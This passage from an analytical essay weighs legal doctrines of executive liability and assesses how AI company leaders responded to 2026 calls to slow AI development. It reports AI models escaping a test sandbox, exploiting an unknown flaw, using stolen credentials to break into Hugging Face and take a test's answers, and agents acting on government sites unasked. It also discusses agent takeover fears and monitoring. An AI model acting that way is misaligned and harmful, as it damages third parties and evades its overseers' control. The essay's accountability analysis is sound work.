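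The American responsible corporate officer doctrine is harsher. Courts can convict an executive of a misdemeanour under food and drug law even if he didn't know about the violation, as long as he had the authority to prevent or correct it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain with rats in its Baltimore warehouse. After inspectors warned him, he had delegated the problem to subordinates. His fine was only $250, but the offence carries up to a year in prison. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

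Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010 sickened thousands of people, two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg pleaded guilty and received three-month prison sentences, which an appeals court upheld in 2016. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty over the company's false claims that its painkiller OxyContin was less addictive than rival drugs. They paid a combined $34.5 million and did not go to prison. The case didn't reform the company, which remained under the control of the family that owned it and pleaded guilty in 2020 to further crimes covering the ten years after the first plea. Punishing the executive who signs off a release at a frontier developer would achieve just as little if a founder above him kept demanding speed.

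Applying either model to AI would require a legal duty that a leader could breach. Food law forbids the sale of contaminated food, but SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their own rules, follow them and tell the truth. Legislators could require developers to complete specified tests before releasing a powerful model or using it internally. The tests would have to be clear enough for chief executives to know whether they had complied, and that is harder to achieve for AI than for keeping rats out of a food warehouse.

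Each developer would also have to name the person who decides on a release. OpenAI's framework already gives that decision to Altman or someone he designates. A law should prevent him from avoiding blame by delegating the decision, perhaps by holding him responsible for whom he chose and any pressure he put on them. It should also require evaluators and internal testers to send serious warnings in writing to the named person, who would otherwise have a reason to avoid hearing them.

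The British standard of reasonable steps suits AI better than strict liability. Experts still disagree about what the tests show, and a leader who faced prison for an unforeseeable failure might withhold useful models or leave the job to someone less scrupulous. The penalty would also have to matter to the leader. British financial firms aren't allowed to pay their managers' fines or insure managers against them, but even a fine they had to pay themselves would mean little to Musk or Zuckerberg. A ban from running a frontier developer would matter much more, and a founder's votes couldn't overturn it.

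### Matching the means to the finding

The table gives the most suitable response to each finding about a leader. If that response depends on a law that doesn't exist yet, the table also gives the best substitute available now.

| Finding | Means that fits | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Dismissal by the board if he misled directors; a securities or consumer protection case if he misled investors or customers | A specific false statement, and what he knew when he made it | Staff may bring him back, and Musk and Zuckerberg control the votes |
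| Recklessness | A personal duty to take reasonable steps, with a ban for serious breaches; until then, dismissal or a shareholder suit over poor oversight | A written warning, and proof that he controlled the decision | Lawmakers would have to create the duty, and shareholder suits often end with insurers paying |
| Broken promise | An evaluator to detect it, then publicity, or enforcement by an attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission where the law allows | The exact wording and date, and the first occasion when keeping it was expensive | The company can redact the evidence or rewrite the promise |
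| Bad incentives | New rules on testing, executive pay and the choice of auditors, applied to every developer | Bonus terms, funding deadlines and lobbying records | New rules take time, and the companies will help to write them |

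## A worked assessment of the 2026 calls to slow AI

Between June and November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development, and both companies held back some of their own work. Some observers thought the leaders were frightened, while others thought they were protecting their businesses or doing too little to matter. All five leaders took a public position on slowing down, so the episode is a good case for trying the whole procedure, from gathering the record to choosing a means of accountability.

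### From the Hugging Face attack to Anthropic's delay

In early June the two companies emphasized different things. The Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing AI, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model. The models broke out of a closed test environment, found and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained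 the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. According to Axios, Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to pause training.

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared a week later. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

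On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk level in its safety framework.

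Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company had suspended some security tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training had resumed before the disclosure.

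In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal together without regard for anyone else. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. Karpf noted that week that Altman and Musk had responded favourably.

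OpenAI again stopped training its latest models on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

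Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19. Eleven days later, in his second essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

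### A record made mostly of announcements

Most of this evidence comes from what the companies and their leaders published at the time. It is good evidence of what they announced and when, but much weaker evidence of what happened inside the companies, because nobody has testified under oath about these decisions and outsiders can't see a training run start or stop.

Even the number of pauses is uncertain. Condon counts the September pause at OpenAI as the second in three months and dates the first to July. OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in August, which may have been a separate decision or a continuation of the July pause. The company could settle this by publishing the dates it stopped and restarted each run.

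News reports also conflated two of Anthropic's decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's public release. But the essay passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, applies the six weeks to pretraining. The pause on releases was separate and had no end date. The difference matters because holding back a finished model loses sales immediately, whereas starting a training run late loses them months later, if at all.

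The date of the decision to delay is also missing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on it, and the run had been due to start in November, so the company may have decided before or after it sold its shares. People buying shares would want to know that the next model was running late. An assessor should find out when the company decided and, if that was before November 19, check what it told investors in the final prospectus.

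The petition is good evidence of what many employees thought, but we can learn little from it about their bosses. An unofficial copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories on July 28, 267 of them anonymous. Of the five leaders, only Amodei is among the 20 signatories shown first on the petition's website. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which is plausible, but his statement is the only evidence we have for it.

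### Pressure to hurry and pressure to wait

Both companies faced real commercial pressure, and at OpenAI it was growing. OpenAI's August pause came as investors complained that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Anthropic had new public shareholders and enormous spending commitments when it announced its delay.

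There was also pressure in the other direction. Johnson reports that models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments over the summer. Democrats had won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI. Anthropic was also losing support among people who worry about AI safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition had declared Anthropic an unsafe company days before its shares began trading, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. A leader who cared only about Anthropic's reputation would have had reasons to announce something reassuring in November.

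The White House mostly pushed for faster AI development. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An AI company leader could therefore call for a legal slowdown that month with little risk that it would become law. By the end of November, with a new Congress about to convene, the same call was more likely to lead to a law that would bind the leader who made it.

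Altman and Amodei each acted against commercial pressure at least once. Altman kept OpenAI's largest planned run on hold while investors were asking for faster growth. Amodei delayed a run although, by his account, no incident had forced him to. But Anthropic's delay was less risky because OpenAI, its closest rival, was also losing time during its autumn pause.

### What the measures cost and what they gained

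Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead over the next company is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would give the public a median of only two to three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The main reason is probably that Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments and look for better training methods during the delay, so the pretraining run would start later but with a better design.

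The 14-day wait could achieve more, because it holds back the AI models that speed up research. The group's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei also proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The estimated delays from that are about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work, generously assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

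Lifland stresses that all these figures are highly uncertain. They come from a model of how AI research speeds itself up, and nobody can yet check that model against events. The 14-day estimate also depends on whether Anthropic keeps an experiment going for years if necessary, and on how often it decides that a model "advances the frontier". A company that applied the wait to one model in three would gain much less time than estimated.

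Lifland's argument also affects how much the delay hurts Anthropic. If research that continues during the delay recovers most of the six weeks, Anthropic loses little of its technical lead. If Amodei is right that the loss is very substantial, the run must matter more than the forecasters think, and delaying it should also put off some danger. Lifland and Amodei can both be partly right, because Anthropic may have to wait the full six weeks to sell a new product while its research hardly slows.

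Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the delay may not explain the rise, because rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption using AI, and some buyers may have been reacting to those. The company hasn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts have dismissed parts of them.

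The staff transfers may be the largest sacrifice among these measures. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. A company can't get back the months its researchers spend on other work. It would help to know how many people remain on the model-building teams and how quickly the company replaces those who leave them.

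These acts are some evidence of sincerity, and invented figures can show roughly how much. The calculation starts at 60%, the earlier estimate for a leader who has warned the public, and ignores everything else known about him. If a sincere leader in Amodei's position would have announced such a delay half the time, and a strategic one a quarter of the time, given the critics and the new Congress, the estimate rises to 75%. For OpenAI's pauses, the figures might be 90% and 75%, because almost any chief executive would stop to check after his company's models had attacked another business. The estimate would then rise from 60% to only 64%.

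### Promises with missing conditions

Anthropic was fairly specific about its training delay, giving the stage of training, the original month and the earliest new month. But outsiders don't know when in November the run would have begun, and they can't tell when it does begin. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, and Amodei did not say in the published passage what progress would be enough.

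The trigger for the 14-day wait is unclear, since Anthropic decides which models count. The wait covers only capabilities research, so staff could use a new model immediately for safety research or other work. That exception makes sense because faster safety research is part of the purpose, but somebody has to judge whether a project is safety or capabilities research, and the two often overlap. For example, a better test for a new way to control models may also help engineers train stronger ones.

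Outsiders can't check OpenAI's promise to resume when it is "confident" in its safeguards, but some of the work behind it is easier to measure. 刘 reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and that the company estimated the system would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An evaluator could test the alert time by planting a suspicious action. After an attack that Hugging Face noticed first, such a test would be more informative than another statement of confidence.

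According to Nolan, OpenAI had also made an earlier promise, in its safety framework, to pause development at the "critical" level until it could build better controls, and several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this at the time. In August, it said that Astra might be at the critical level and that it had paused part of its training. It therefore at least partly kept its promise, but smaller runs continued, and an assessor would have to compare them with the framework's exact wording.

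METR's embedded team is probably in the best position to check Anthropic's promises. Both promises can be checked if METR reports the dates when pretraining began and when capabilities researchers first used the new model. If Anthropic redacts those dates, readers will have to trust the company.

### Four readings of Amodei's essays

The strongest sign of sincere alarm is how much Amodei committed himself to. He gave a dated forecast of a disaster, which could embarrass him by the autumn of 2027. He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave, so extra time would have been of little use, but that by 2026 there was plenty to study. In his second essay, he opposed weakening AI companies' liability for harm they cause, and wanted states to stay free in most areas to pass stronger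 laws than Congress does. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, strongly agreed with both positions. They would cost Anthropic money if its models hurt someone, and the second goes further than the draft bill that leaked in October.

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In his view, all the September proposals benefited Anthropic, which was leading the race, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The first essay gives this view some support. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in front, and Amodei wrote in that essay that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

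Karpf wrote before the November delay, which fits his account less well. Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to match it, so they could use the six weeks to catch up. The share sale is also weaker evidence than he suggests. Postponing it would not by itself have slowed the development of any model, though the $81 billion it raised will help pay for stronger ones. Karpf's prediction that Anthropic would revise its proposals when they got in its way is a better test, and there should be some chances to apply it in 2027.

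The third reading is that the measures are sincere but too small. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the training delay provides less than 1% of a year, and even a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would provide only months. But Amodei expected the year or two to come from coordination between companies, and never claimed Anthropic could provide it alone.

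Lifland thinks even a year or two wouldn't be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He also disagrees with Amodei about the method, preferring to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research because experts can't yet judge reliably whether safeguards are good enough. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

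Mowshowitz objects to the theory behind both essays, which he summarises as the belief that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that they will do the same for much more capable ones. If he is right, a careful company could keep every promise in the essays and still build something it can't control.

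Finally, the pauses may have been part of ordinary competition. Mills and Sabin pointed out in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Both companies kept buying computing power, which is why Cowen doubted their talk of a pause. Anthropic also introduced a new model three weeks before the second essay. One reader of StanislavKrym suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. In August, users similarly wondered about OpenAI, and whether companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly.

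Outsiders can't rule this out, but it explains only part of what Anthropic did. A normal gap between runs would not require moving more than 100 people to other teams indefinitely. Another reader argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is somewhat reassuring, though many employees might not know the original schedule.

The most likely explanation combines two of these readings. Amodei seems to be sincerely alarmed, and willing to give up several weeks and a lot of staff time, but the measures are small compared with the danger he describes. He may think that a larger sacrifice would let someone less careful take the lead, though that belief also suits his company.

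### The other leaders by the same steps

Altman did more in this episode than his critics sometimes acknowledge. OpenAI paused parts of its training at least twice, and he discussed pacing with White House officials. But he also said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so the immediate commercial cost was small. Every pause followed an embarrassing disclosure, so it is hard to tell whether he acted out of concern or to control the damage. The best test is OpenAI's largest planned training run. If Altman kept it on hold for months after the news coverage died down, that would be fairly good evidence of concern.

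Musk praised Amodei's proposal. That praise did not commit xAI to anything, and xAI would benefit if stronger rivals slowed down, as it would have in 2023. The reports on the summer's pauses describe none at xAI. SpaceX later accepted the White House accord, but so did its main rivals. This is too little evidence to judge Musk's motives. An assessor can fairly say that he voiced support for a slowdown, and should ask what his company has delayed.

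Google's record is also thin, partly because it is unclear whose decisions to examine. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported that, about two weeks before the petition appeared, Hassabis had proposed a US-led body able to slow the whole industry. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety signed the petition, but the company's official account posted no comment that day, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Hassabis stepped back in August, so Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would now decide whether to delay a Gemini model, and neither appears in the reporting on the petition or the pauses. Google's models had also escaped from tests, so it would be reasonable to ask both men what they paused as a result.

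Zuckerberg opposed the petition on the day it appeared, arguing that predicting doom and centralising control over AI was itself more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it. Zuckerberg's words and actions are consistent here, but he still owes an account of Meta's incidents, because a company should keep its models out of other people's computers whether or not it believes AI could cause extinction.

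### The excuse, and who is responsible for what

The petition's signatories described competitive pressure that leaders could use as an excuse to wait for the government to act. But OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 and remained at the front of the field, so that pressure doesn't justify refusing to pause for a few weeks. It may justify refusing a longer pause. Nobody has tried pausing for six months, and a company that did might permanently lose customers and researchers.

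Amodei's fear of China doesn't rule out short delays either. He puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, even if research stopped completely. The many years of delay that Lifland wants would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too.

OpenAI's leaders are responsible for running a hacking test that their staff could not contain and did not trace until days after the victim noticed. The public record doesn't show who approved the test environment or whether anyone warned that it was weak, so it is too early to say how much Altman is to blame. Anthropic's incidents included a test environment that an outside company had misconfigured, which divides responsibility further. Trump and Congress are responsible for the lack of any binding rule on pacing. Amodei can't create that rule, but he is still responsible for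 deciding what counts as enough progress in January.

This record doesn't show that any leader lied about a pause, so it doesn't support dismissal or a lawsuit on that ground. Independent checks on the dates and a law that applied to every developer would suit the findings better.

The first useful evidence should arrive in January, when Anthropic must start its training run or explain why it is still waiting. Amodei's forecast about a group of agents taking over the internet covers March to September 2027. If no group is close to being able to do this by the end of September, he was too pessimistic, though he may still have been sincere. In the table, high confidence means new evidence probably won't overturn the finding, and low confidence means one good document could overturn it.

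| Step | Finding | Confidence | What could change it in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Good on what the companies announced, poor on what they did | High | Evaluators publish the dates of pauses and training runs |
| Competition | It discouraged long pauses but left room for delays of several weeks | Moderate | A company loses major customers or its technical lead after a short delay |
| Motives: Amodei | Probably sincere alarm, alongside strong commercial aims | Moderate | He extends the delay after a rival releases a better model, or drops it for that reason |
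| Motives: Altman | Some concern, hard to separate from damage control | Low | OpenAI delays a model without an incident, or records show why its largest run was on hold |
| Motives: Musk and Google's leaders | Too little evidence to judge | High that the record is thin | Either company delays a model at a real cost, or lobbies against a binding slowdown |
| Cost and effect | Anthropic gave up staff time and some speed, and gained days or weeks for the public | Moderate | The 14-day wait lapses, becomes permanent or grows longer |
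| Promises | Anthropic's dates are specific but hard to verify, and OpenAI's condition for resuming is vague | High | METR confirms Anthropic's dates, or OpenAI publishes measurable conditions |
| Excuse | "We can't slow down alone" fails for a few weeks and is untested for longer | Moderate | A company pauses for several months, or rivals agree to a checked slowdown and a leader refuses |
| Responsibility | Each leader answers for his own company's tests, and the government for the lack of a common rule | Moderate | Documents show who approved the Hugging Face test and what warnings they had |
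| Accountability | Independent checks and a law for every developer fit best | Moderate | Evidence appears that a company misstated a pause, which would justify action against those responsible |
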